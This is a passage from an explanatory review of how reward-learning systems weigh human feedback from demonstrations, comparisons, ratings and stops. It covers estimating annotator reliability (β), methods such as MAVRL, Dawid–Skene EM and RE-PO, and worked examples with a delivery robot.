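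Demonstrations violate the assumption most obviously. Suppose the demonstration that favoured "fast" consists of ten steps, each a choice between a careful move and a quick one, and the owner made the quick move every time. The step-by-step formula multiplies ten probabilities, so with β at 1 the demonstration subtracts 10 from the log-odds of "safe". The total is now 3 − 10 = −7, and the probability of "safe" drops from 88% to about 0.1%. This would be right if the owner had ten separate reasons for the ten quick moves. If the joystick was sticking forwards, or the owner was late that morning, the ten moves have one cause and should count as something closer to one choice. Scoring the route as a whole doesn't help, because the reward of a route is the sum of the rewards of its steps, so an all-careful route and an all-quick route still differ by ten units.

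Survey statisticians have a rough correction for correlated answers. If the errors in n answers have an average correlation of r, the answers are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten steps with a correlation of 0.5 would count as about 1.8 independent steps, and the designer could get a similar effect by dividing the demonstration's β by 5.5. The adjusted β would then depend on the length of the demonstration as well as on how reliable the person is at each step.

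People's mistakes tend to repeat. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. A model that assumes these errors are independent still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats each morning's choice as unrelated to the others. In this example the reward function is known. A robot using the same model to infer the reward function would count the four mornings as four separate signs that the person likes something about route A.

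Laidlaw and Dragan propose that people choose a whole policy, with probability proportional to exp(β × the policy's expected total reward). The model can therefore detect a habit in someone's earlier actions and predict that it will continue. They tested it on recorded human play in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. It predicted people's moves far better than the version with independent errors, which did no better than random guessing in some kitchens. It adapted within a game of under three minutes and did about as well as a model trained on much more human data. Laidlaw and Dragan hope the model will also improve estimates of unknown reward functions, but this experiment did not test that because the players' goal was known in advance.

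*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change by letting β vary with the situation. The model could then treat an owner as reliable on open streets and unreliable at awkward corners, but using a different β at each step does not by itself link the errors from one step to the next.

Errors can be linked across channels too. Customers who never see the pedestrians will favour quick deliveries in both their ratings and their comparisons, so multiplying the likelihoods counts the same error twice. More data makes this worse. Suppose these customers pick the quick option 60% of the time when the careful one is better, and the designer gives them a β of 1. Each answer then moves the log-odds by an average of 0.2 towards the wrong reward function. After a hundred answers, the posterior favours it by odds of nearly 500 million to one.

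The product also leaves out the person's choice of channel, which is itself evidence. An owner who hits the stop button has chosen not to nudge the robot or call out an instruction, which suggests that stopping was the better response. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a meta-choice and model it with the same exponential formula and a separate β. Their experiments suggest that ignoring it can waste useful information.

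### MAVRL

The calculation is easy with two candidate reward functions, but a neural network can represent a practically endless number of them, and no computer can work out the likelihood of the feedback under each one. Baur and colleagues presented MAVRL at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning to approximate the result for four channels: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops.

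The model centres on a network that takes one step of behaviour and outputs a mean and a variance for that step's reward. The variance measures how uncertain the estimate is. All four channels share this network, which Baur and colleagues call the reward encoder. During training, MAVRL draws random rewards from these means and variances and adds them up along each trajectory. A second network estimates Q, which is used in the formulas for demonstrations and stops. The four likelihood formulas then give the probability of the recorded feedback under the sampled rewards. Training adjusts both networks and the rating cutpoints to make the recorded feedback more probable.

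All of this happens through a single objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

objective = (average log-likelihood of each channel's feedback, added up over the channels) − λ_KL × (distance of the reward estimates from the prior) + λ_TD × (agreement between the two networks)

The λ_KL term pulls the reward estimates towards a default distribution wherever there is little feedback. The λ_TD term links the networks, because a step's Q should equal its reward plus the next step's discounted Q. To add a fifth channel, a designer would only have to write its likelihood formula.

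Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL in three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). In each environment, they trained a policy on the learned reward model and measured how much true reward it earned. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and one trained directly on the true reward gets 100. For four of the environments, they also trained a separate reward model on each channel and averaged the results.

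| Environment | Best single channel | Average of separate reward models | MAVRL, all four channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with cliffs | 84.1 (stops) | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 (comparisons) | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 59.9 | 93.5 |

In CartPole and Acrobot, several single channels already scored close to 100, which left nothing to gain from combining them.

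Averaging did badly everywhere except in the sparse grid. Baur and colleagues attribute this to separately trained reward models having different scales. This can happen under the Bradley–Terry formula because comparisons alone do not fix the size of the rewards. If one model's rewards run from −100 to 100 and another's from −1 to 1, a plain average will mostly follow the first, regardless of which channel is more reliable. But a plain average is a weak baseline, and Baur and colleagues did not compare MAVRL with a single reward model trained with well-tuned loss weights. Their other main comparison was with a slower sampling method for estimating the posterior. In the grid worlds, MAVRL performed as well or better and took about 5 seconds per training run, while the sampling method took about 155.

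Maps of the estimated rewards in the grid worlds show why the channels complement each other. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the demonstrated path and little information elsewhere. Comparisons covered more ground but sometimes gave high rewards to squares that the robot merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal, and stops identified the places to avoid.

Some of the improvement came from having more feedback. In the grid worlds, the demonstration-only system had one demonstration, while the full system had that demonstration plus 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. Baur and colleagues therefore also ran experiments that gave every system the same total amount of feedback. In the grids, the benefit of using all four channels disappeared. The full system scored 61.9 with cliffs, compared with 61.6 for the best single channel. It scored 52.9 against 70.0 with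 sparse rewards, and 46.3 against 74.5 with traps. Combining only demonstrations and ratings still beat the best single channel with cliffs, where the pair scored 99.1, and with sparse rewards, where it scored 88.2.

LunarLander is the most puzzling case. Demonstrations alone scored 115.7, and scores can exceed 100 because the policy that defines 100 is only approximately optimal. Adding ratings or stops to the demonstrations reduced the score to about 105, and adding comparisons reduced it to 75.6. All four channels together scored 93.5. If the likelihoods are correct and the calculation is exact, extra evidence should not make decisions worse on average. The likelihoods matched the simulated feedback, so the loss probably comes from the approximation or the training procedure. The mix of feedback also seems to matter, since the combined score rose to 112.4 when a computer search chose how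 to divide 256 pieces of feedback among the four channels. But the search used the true reward to evaluate each division, and a designer working with real people would not have that.

### Does MAVRL remove the need for manual weights?

Baur and colleagues' model can work out how much weight to give each feedback type only once someone has supplied the noise settings, though their summary for general readers says it "figures out for itself how much each feedback type should count". In the experiments, β was 5 for comparisons. For demonstrations, it was 10 in the grid worlds and 5 in the control tasks. These values are not directly comparable as weights, because the β for comparisons multiplies the average reward per step, while the β for demonstrations multiplies the total future reward. The rating formula has no β, which is equivalent to a β of 1 on the average reward per step. The designers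 had therefore already decided how far to trust each channel, and in the robot example that decision alone moved the probability of "safe" from 92% to 27%.

Baur and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose the noise settings, and suggest that a future version could infer them from the feedback. They tested the effect of wrong settings separately. Unlike a loss weight, even a hand-chosen β specifies how often people are expected to make mistakes, so a designer can check it against their behaviour.

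MAVRL's objective also weights the channels in a way that does not follow from the product rule. Multiplying likelihoods means adding log-likelihoods, so each of 64 comparisons should count in full. MAVRL instead averages the log-likelihoods within each channel, which gives every channel the same weight however much feedback it contains. In the grid worlds, one demonstration therefore counts as much as 256 stops. In the vote-counting example with every β at 1, averaging the three comparisons before combining them with the one demonstration would leave "safe" at 50% instead of 88%. Averaging might be a sensible precaution when the errors within a channel are linked, but it discards the information that a large, independent sample provides. Baur and colleagues also list an "importance-weighting toggle" among the settings they tuned in the equal-budget experiments, so some of the weighting may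 have been adjustable.

A program simulated all the feedback in these experiments, using the Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons, the ordered logit formula for ratings and the shortfall formula for stops. In the main experiments, MAVRL assumed the same noise settings that generated the feedback. Mistakes at different steps of a demonstration were independent given the state, and every simulated owner knew about the side street. The results therefore show that the method can work when its model of people is right. Baur and colleagues name real human feedback, with its biases and inconsistencies, as the next thing to try. For that, a designer would need a value of β for each channel, which isn't known in advance for real people.

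## Can reliability be measured against a known goal?

Each probability model needs a value of β, but the feedback alone can't determine it. The choice formula always multiplies β by a difference in reward, so doubling β and halving every reward predicts exactly the same choices. An owner whose choices often go against the best-fitting reward function might therefore be unreliable, or might see little difference in reward between the options.

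### Careless people and close calls

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that someone who judges a pair correctly 90% of the time will be right only 75% of the time if their noise doubles or if the gap between the two options halves. An accuracy of 75% could therefore come from a careless person judging an easy pair or a careful person judging a hard one.

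*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a wrong assumption about the players' reliability distorts the scale of every estimated reward. One solution is to fix the unit in advance, as the parcel robot's score does by subtracting one unit per minute. If the owner then picks the ring path over the market square 88% of the time and the side street over the ring path 73% of the time, only c = 1.5 and β = 1 fit. However, this works only if the score is complete. If the owner also dislikes cobbles and the score omits them, that consistent preference will look like unreliability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) similarly lets reliability vary from case to case but fixes part of the reliability formula in advance, because reliability and reward would otherwise be indistinguishable.

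Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a second kind of judgement to set the scale. Their model gives each chatbot response an average quality and a spread, which is wider when people disagree more. They prove that comparisons alone cannot fix the scale, because multiplying every average and every spread by the same number changes no prediction. They therefore add two coarse labels per response, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements put a response above the low bar and 50% put it above the high bar, its average must be 1 and its spread 1. If the first figure is only 69%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2.

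Adding these labels improved reward models on four datasets where annotators disagree, although the labels came from other reward models and AI judges. The method also assumes that the same spread applies to comparing two responses and to judging one response against a threshold, so a designer can't use it to find out which of those two channels is noisier.

### Fitting β when the rewards are known

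Calibration removes the ambiguity by having people give feedback towards a known goal. The designer might tell volunteers to drive as if one close pass were as bad as 1.5 extra minutes of driving. The reward of every route is then known, leaving β as the only unknown.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much this helps. They choose the β that makes the following quantity, added up over all the calibration answers, as large as possible:

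β × (reward of the person's choice) − log(sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options)

The logarithm of the choice formula reaches its maximum at the β where a simulated person would earn the same average reward as the real one. Suppose a volunteer makes 20 deliveries, 14 by the side street, five by the ring path and one through the square. Their average reward is 0.4 units below that of the best route, and the formula predicts that shortfall at a β of about 0.9. If the volunteer had taken the side street all 20 times, the fitted β would be infinite, so a designer needs a cap or a prior on β.

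*Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (2015) studies the same statistical problem, with known option values and an unknown noise level. It also covers noise that changes over time along a known curve, which could describe an annotator who becomes more consistent with practice.

Even if the designer picks the most informative pairs, an estimate of β from 20 comparisons still has a standard error of about a third of β. Ghosal and colleagues report average errors of only 0.05 to 0.06 for their three channels, but do not say which values of β this covers. For comparisons, errors that small are plausible from 20 answers only if β is well below 1.

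Earlier researchers mostly skipped calibration and used one value of β for every channel. This practice continues in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which covers six kinds of feedback. Its baseline sets β to infinity, which assumes that people never make mistakes, before the paper goes on to noisier feedback.

Ghosal and colleagues ran their main simulations on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. A reward function gives each of the four colours a value, and the researchers scaled these values to a standard overall size to fix the unit. They considered 1,000 candidate reward functions, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly. The simulated person gave feedback through three channels: demonstrations, comparisons and stops. For a stop, the person saw the robot's planned path and chose where to cut it off.

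For each channel, the simulated person gave five pieces of feedback towards each of four known reward functions and then five towards a hidden one. Ghosal and colleagues compared inference with β set to the default of 1, the fitted value and the true value. They measured regret, the reward lost by acting on the estimated reward function instead of the true one. They scaled it so that 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as acting at random.

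The fitted β did about as well as the true β in all three channels. The default β of 1 did much worse when the feedback was very noisy, because it was too high. When the person was more reliable than a β of 1 implies, using the default hardly raised regret.

### Why guessing too high does more harm

An example shows where the asymmetry comes from. Suppose the owner makes ten deliveries, nine by the side street and one, by mistake, along the ring path. The designer is deciding whether c is 1.5, its true value, or 2.5, which would make the two routes equally good.

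If c is 1.5, the mistake loses one unit of reward, and the formula gives it a probability of at most exp(−β), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. The nine correct drives can offset this only up to a point, because each has a probability of at most 100%. If c is 2.5, each of the ten drives has a probability of about a half for any β of 1 or more. At a high enough β, one mistake therefore outweighs nine correct drives. With a β near zero, every route is about equally likely under either value of c, so the ten drives barely change the estimate.

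| Assumed β | Odds after ten drives |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.6 to 1 in favour of 2.5 |
| 1 | 12 to 1 in favour of 1.5 |
| 2.2 (the fitted value if c is 1.5) | 39 to 1 in favour of 1.5 |
| 10 | 22 to 1 in favour of 2.5 |
| 20 | about 470,000 to 1 in favour of 2.5 |

Guessing 1 instead of 2.2 lowers the designer's confidence somewhat, while guessing 10 reverses the conclusion. Guessing 0.1 also favours the wrong value, but only by 1.6 to 1, which is close to even odds. The odds stay this close to even only when there is little feedback. After 100 drives in the same proportions, a designer who guessed 0.1 would favour the wrong value by more than 100 to 1.

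Ghosal and colleagues prove the general form of the exponential step, and that at a β of zero the estimate stays where it started. They conclude that a designer without a good estimate of β should err on the low side. They also argue that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is a best fit whatever β the designer assumes. That claim is too strong, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. For example, if a flawless owner always drives the side street and the designer assumes a β of 1, the best-fitting c is about 1.27 instead of 1.5.

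The robot would still take the side street, so the error is harmless on this map. In the simulations, too, underestimating β barely affected regret, but it made the estimated tile values less accurate.

### When the mistakes are not random

Real people also make systematic errors, which no value of β describes exactly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three kinds. A short-sighted person gives too little weight to later rewards, another judges a route by its most intense moments, and an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Each simulated person also made random mistakes with a β of 1, so the default value matched the random part of the error.

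For demonstrations, fitting β still reduced regret when demonstrators were short-sighted or attended to extremes, but not when they were optimistic. With both short-sightedness and attention to extremes at moderate strength, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for a program that had an exact model of the errors.

Whether fitting works seems to depend on two conditions. First, the fitted β has to carry over from the calibration goals to the real one. It stayed fairly constant across goals for short-sighted people but varied widely for optimists, so a value fitted to an optimist on one goal could be wrong for the next. Second, the person's behaviour has to differ from one reward function to another. When people were severely short-sighted, the fitted β carried over well, but many reward functions explained their behaviour equally well, so the program could not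 identify the right one.

An error can also affect one channel but not another. Someone who misjudges how the robot will move may plan a poor demonstration but still compare two finished recordings correctly. Calibrating each channel separately could reveal this difference. In the same simulations, fitting β to short-sighted comparisons helped over a narrower range of short-sightedness, and fitting it to short-sighted stops made little difference.

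Lowering β gives a biased channel less weight but doesn't correct the direction of its errors. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) paired sound and biased answers to questions designed to trigger known reasoning errors, such as the gambler's fallacy. Their simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four, so a reward model trained with any single positive β for the whole channel would learn to prefer it too.

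Horter and colleagues instead set β separately for each comparison. An AI judge estimated how likely it was that the chosen answer reflected a bias, and β fell as that estimate rose. On one of the two datasets, which covers 30 biases, the researchers used twenty labelled examples per bias to find where the judge's verdicts were consistently backwards, and reversed them. A language model trained this way chose the sound answer more often than one trained without the adjustment, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But every question had a known best answer, and the researchers used those answers to tune how sharply β fell. Bias may be much harder for a judge to recognise in a preference between two essays.

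### Which channel to ask for next

β also affects which questions are worth asking. A program can calculate how much each possible question is expected to narrow its estimate, and ask the most informative one. In the robot's town, suppose that c could be 0.3, 1.5 or 3 with equal probability. The best route is then the square, the side street or the ring path respectively. The table shows the expected information from one demonstration and from the best comparison, which is the square against the ring path. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

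| β for both channels | One demonstration | One comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.02 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.65 bits |
| 3 | 1.04 bits | 0.91 bits |

A reliable owner's demonstration can identify any of the three values, while a comparison can only separate the lowest from the other two. An unreliable owner will often demonstrate the side street, which is not an option in the comparison. That demonstration reveals little because the side street is a reasonable choice under all three values.

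Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal on their grids. Comparisons were the most informative channel at low β and demonstrations at high β, even though the simulated person was equally reliable in both channels. This limits the finding by Jeon and colleagues that a program does best by asking for demonstrations first and comparisons later. Their experiment treated every answer as correct and discarded any reward function that conflicted with it, which amounts to an infinite β. Starting with demonstrations is therefore good advice when people are reliable, but it may be the wrong order when their input is noisy, as when someone steers with a laggy joystick.

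Channels usually differ in reliability too. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. They gave the program either the true values or the default of 1, separately for choosing questions and for interpreting the answers. Having the true values when choosing questions mattered a great deal, because with the default the program underrated the reliability of comparisons tenfold, overrated that of demonstrations tenfold, and so asked for the wrong kinds of feedback.

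The balance shifted in another test, where the true reliability values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, but the program assumed 10 for all three. It still mostly asked for demonstrations, the most reliable channel, so its questions were reasonable and the harm came from trusting the answers too much.

These results complicate the advice to guess low. For a single channel with little feedback, a low guess mostly makes the program less confident. With several channels, a low guess for the best one can make the program choose a worse one. A high guess for a poor channel can do the same. Suppose the robot's designer assumes a β of 3 for both channels and therefore asks for demonstrations, expecting 1.04 bits from each one. If the true β for demonstrations is 0.1, each carries about 0.02 bits, while a comparison would have supplied 0.91.

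Lowering every β by the same factor is safer, but it can still change which channel the program chooses. If the true β is 3 for both channels and the designer assumes 1, the program will request a comparison and get 0.91 bits of information instead of 1.04. That loss is small compared with the loss from getting the two channels' relative reliability badly wrong.

The calculation also ignores differences in how much of people's time each question takes. Jeon and colleagues point out that a designer could subtract a penalty for that time, but Ghosal and colleagues did not include one.

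### When a less reliable person is more informative

The same calculation can choose which person to ask, and the most reliable person is not always the best choice. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues explain in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) that a person's occasional mistakes show how close two options are in value, which answers from someone who never errs cannot show.

They simulated 21 teachers who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether the food was vegan. The teachers all had the same preferences, but their β ranged from 0 to 4. For each randomly chosen pair, the program asked the teacher whose answer should reduce its expected error most. Over 100 questions, this method did better than always asking the most reliable teacher, asking one at random or always asking a teacher with a β of 1. The program favoured reliable teachers at first, to learn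 which features were good or bad, and then moved to less reliable ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

For the robot's routes, when the gap between the ring path and the square is two units, the person whose answers give the most information about that gap has a β of about 1.2 and errs 8% of the time. Someone with a β of 4 almost never errs on this pair, but each of their answers gives only about a twentieth as much information about the gap.

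Noise helped here only because Barnett and colleagues drew the pairs at random, so the program could get an informative mistake only by choosing a different teacher. A designer who can choose the pairs could instead ask the reliable person about two closer options, and would learn more from each answer.

The method also brings back the original ambiguity, because a wrong β for the teacher would distort the estimated gap. Barnett and colleagues assumed the program had the exact value of every β. They leave estimating β to later work, along with allowing for systematic errors and for teachers who want different things.

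### Giving real people a known goal

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people on the same kind of grid. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. To make demonstrating difficult, the researchers had the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

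The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five. The fitted β gave better results than the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the program chose between the two channels (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), because people answered almost perfectly.

These p-values probably overstate the evidence because they appear to treat the study's 35 trials as independent, when the trials came from only seven people. Participants also gave all their demonstrations before their comparisons, so some of the difference in reliability could come from practice. The study still shows that calibration can help with real human errors, at least where the interface makes one channel much harder than the other.

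A β measured on an assigned goal may not apply to a person's own goals. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours simplicity over practicality, and that getting someone to adopt a reward function may be difficult outside a game. People can misread an assigned goal or forget part of it, and those mistakes will show up as unreliability in the fitted β. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which judges people's preferences against a reward function given to them, similarly acknowledges that training may change people's answers simply by helping them understand the assigned goal better. The fitted β could also overstate reliability. A table of points per colour is much more definite than most people's wishes, so someone could apply it consistently and still waver about what they want.

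Reliability is easier to measure in driving, because the designer can often calculate the right answer. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) asked 34 people to correct a simulated car's steering in 12 recorded drives, and used a path planner to calculate the best steering at each moment. They then trained a network to learn each person's style and convert their corrections into better ones. On a drive held out of training, the converted corrections were 63% closer to the planner's.

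This method corrects a bias instead of giving the channel less weight. The learned styles tracked whether people turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and whether they reacted late or early. A single β would have treated all four habits as noise. But the method assumes one right answer. For example, Schrum and colleagues say the network could mistake someone who prefers the scenic route for a bad driver. They measured only the quality of the corrections and left training a car on them for later.

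For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is the golden question, a test item with a known answer hidden among the real ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) fit a version of β to each annotator's answers the same way Ghosal and colleagues did. They argue that golden questions should have a clear answer and look like the rest of the task, and they recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. As candidates, they choose the comparisons a reward model is most certain about. In most of the six datasets they checked, the model agreed with people on more than 90% of the comparisons in its most certain tenth.

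An experiment with 90 annotators compared golden questions with the usual kind of attention check, which tells people which option to select. Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the rest of the task. The accuracy gap between those who passed and those who failed was wider for the golden questions than for the attention checks.

Golden questions measure reliability more narrowly than the grid experiments do, because the designer knows which option is better but not by how much. If an annotator gets 95% of them right, their β is about 1 if the options differ by three units of reward and about 0.5 if they differ by six. The designer can still rank annotators who answer the same questions, but can't predict how often they will err when the options are close. The questions are also easy by design, so they mainly detect inattention. And if the reward model has learned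 a bias that most annotators share, such as a preference for confident wording, annotators with that bias will score higher on the test.

Paying annotators a bonus for passing a test also makes their reliability harder to measure. Liu and colleagues show that the bonus gives annotators a reason to cut their effort until they only just expect to pass. If their effort were fixed, adding golden questions would make the test more decisive at an exponential rate. Because they adjust, the variance of the result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n questions, so quadrupling the number of questions cuts the variance by only a little more than half.

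## Can reliability be inferred from agreement alone?

Calibration requires cases where someone knows the right answer. Without such cases, a designer can still compare the sources with each other. A source that often agrees with good sources is probably good itself, but nobody knows in advance which sources are good.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' reliability from patient records when observers may record the same fact differently and the patient's true response is unavailable. Their method uses expectation–maximisation (EM), which they describe as "slow but sure". It starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It scores each observer against that guess, uses the scores to weight the votes, and guesses the answers again. The guesses are probabilities,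 so an item that divides the observers counts partly towards each answer. The scoring and guessing repeat until the estimates stop changing.

### Three observers

Suppose observers A, B and C watch the same recordings of the parcel robot and say whether each encounter was a close pass. Half of the encounters were. A is right 90% of the time, B 70% and C 60%, and each observer misses close passes as often as they report false ones. The designer doesn't know these accuracies and sees only how often each pair agrees: 66% for A and B, 58% for A and C, and 54% for B and C.

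A agrees with the majority vote 85% of the time, B 81% and C 73%. These first estimates of reliability are too close together, because each observer's own vote helps to decide the majority. Further rounds of EM slowly move them to 90%, 70% and 60%.

With three sources, the designer can also calculate the answer directly. Define a source's edge as twice its accuracy minus one, so that guessing has an edge of 0 and perfection an edge of 1. If errors are independent, then for any two sources:

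2 × agreement rate − 1 = edge of one source × edge of the other

The three agreement rates give products of 0.32 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.08 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that include A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves the square of A's edge:

edge of A = √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8

An edge of 0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, and the same calculation gives 70% for B and 60% for C. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the same product structure, in the covariances between sources, to estimate the accuracies of any number of yes-or-no sources.

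The agreement rates would be identical if the accuracies were 10%, 30% and 40%, because reversing the sign of every edge leaves their pairwise products unchanged. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) notes the same sign ambiguity in its ranking method. To choose between the two solutions, the designer has to assume that the sources are mostly better than chance.

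### When two sources share a bias

The calculation also requires the sources' mistakes to be independent of one another, given the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model.

Now suppose B and C watch footage from the same badly placed camera. B is still right 70% of the time and C 60%, but they tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree on 70% of encounters instead of 54%. Their product rises from 0.08 to 0.40, and the formula gives very different results:

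| Observer | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share a bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 90% | 68% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 72% |

The formula now ranks A, the best observer, last. With the log(p/(1 − p)) weights from the voting rule, B outweighs A and C together, so the weighted vote always follows B and is right 70% of the time, compared with 77% for a plain majority vote. If errors were independent, the weighted vote would follow A and be right 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the majority. Estimating the weights therefore improves accuracy when errors are independent but can reduce it when they are not.

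The designer can't detect the problem from the three agreement rates, because three unknown accuracies can fit them exactly. A fourth observer would provide a check. Suppose D is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Calculating A's accuracy from A, B and D gives 90%, while A, B and C still give 68%, so the designer can tell that some observers share errors, but not which ones. A shared bias between B and C fits all the answers, and so does a shared bias between A and D, with B as the best observer at 95%. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as which observers used which camera.

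### Reliability scores for annotators

Crowd-BT (Chen and colleagues, 2013) later adapted the idea to comparisons. It adds a reliability parameter for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates these parameters together with the items' scores. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle while training a language model, using the model's own predictions in place of the item scores.

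RE-PO gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability that their label matches the preference they would have recorded without error. If the model thinks the chosen response is really better with probability p, the probability that the label is correct is:

confidence = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

If the model gives the chosen response only a 20% chance of being better, a label from an annotator with 90% reliability is still 69% likely to be correct. If the annotator's reliability is 60%, the label is 27% likely to be correct, and training pushes the model mostly towards the rejected response. RE-PO re-estimates each annotator's reliability as the average probability that their labels are correct, and updates it gradually during training.

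Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a set of comparisons that identifies its 227 human annotators. They trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral 7B.

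It is unclear how much of this gain comes from knowing which annotators are reliable. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues used data with no annotator identities and treated every label as if one person had given it. The gains were about as large, at 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. RE-PO can still give less weight to individual labels in that setting, which may account for most of the benefit. For example, it gave a confidence of 0.037, and so almost no weight, to a label favouring a response that named the right category for a film and then rambled through unrelated exercises. The rejected response named the same category and stopped after a sentence.

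The 7-point gain also depended on the starting reliability. Mistral scored 35.5% with a starting value of 0.9, but between 30.9% and 31.4% with values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99, compared with 28.5% for ordinary DPO. The main experiments used 0.9, the value that did best on this benchmark, so another designer would probably see a gain closer to two or three points.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to annotators' true reliabilities if the model already predicts true preferences perfectly. In practice, the model is trained on labels from the same annotators. Someone who disagrees with it gets a lower score, so their labels count for less and change the model less. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat the wrong labels as reliable. They also added artificial noise to copies of a preference dataset and measured true reliability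 against GPT-4o's labels. The estimates followed the true values closely, but the noise was random, as the method assumes.

### Confusion matrices

An annotator who calls too many ties makes a different kind of mistake from one who often picks the wrong winner. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) represents this difference with a confusion matrix for each annotator, as Dawid and Skene did. Each matrix has three rows for the possible truths (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and three columns for the annotator's answers. Each entry is the probability of that answer given that truth.

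EM first calculates the probability of each truth for every comparison by multiplying the relevant entries from the matrices of everyone who judged it. It then recounts each annotator's answers, weighted by those probabilities, to update the matrices. An annotator's reliability score is the average probability of a correct answer across the three truths, so someone whose answers were unrelated to the truth would score 0.33.

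On MultiPref, the average score was 0.646, and most annotators fell between 0.5 and 0.8. RE-PO had given most of the same 227 annotators scores close to 1. Part of the gap comes from ties, which give annotators another way to be wrong, and part may come from RE-PO's optimistic starting values. Because each score depends on the model that produced it, neither can be treated as an annotator's accuracy on its own.

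Huang and colleagues use the matrices to decide which response won and drop the comparisons that come out as ties. On MultiPref, using the matrices raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. They also give contested pairs less weight in training. With their scaling coefficient at 1, a pair on which annotators agree unanimously gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.5. Together, the two changes raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%. The consensus weights alone raised it to 35.8% and the reliability estimates alone to 37.5%, so the estimates account for most of the gain.

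But using the estimates also removes many contested pairs, and that alone may help. Huang and colleagues partly address this by dropping the pairs annotators said they were least confident about, which raised the win rate only to 36.1%. However, the result on their other dataset, from HelpSteer2, supports this explanation. The dataset doesn't record who gave each judgement, so the researchers treated the first judgement on every item as one annotator's, the second as another's, and so on. These six invented annotators received scores from 0.48 to 0.70, and the win rate rose by 3.0 points, slightly more than the 2.7 points with real identities. Huang and colleagues argue that the positions capture real differences in rating behaviour. A simpler explanation is that training on fewer disputed pairs helps whether or not the designer knows who is reliable.

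The scores have two weaknesses. Huang and colleagues say that annotators aren't penalized for judging many ambiguous comparisons, but the method uses the same matrix for an annotator's easy and hard comparisons, so it can only partly correct for difficulty. They also found that scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to annotators who had labelled very few items, which makes those scores closer to missing data than to evidence of carelessness.

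### Borrowing from the average

The usual remedy for sparse data is partial pooling, which moves each person's estimate towards the group average and moves it further when there is less data on that person. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies partial pooling to the way people use a rating scale. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences first predicts a score for each response. Each rater then gets an offset, for scoring high or low in general, and a slope, for stretching or compressing the scale. The weight on the rater's own data is:

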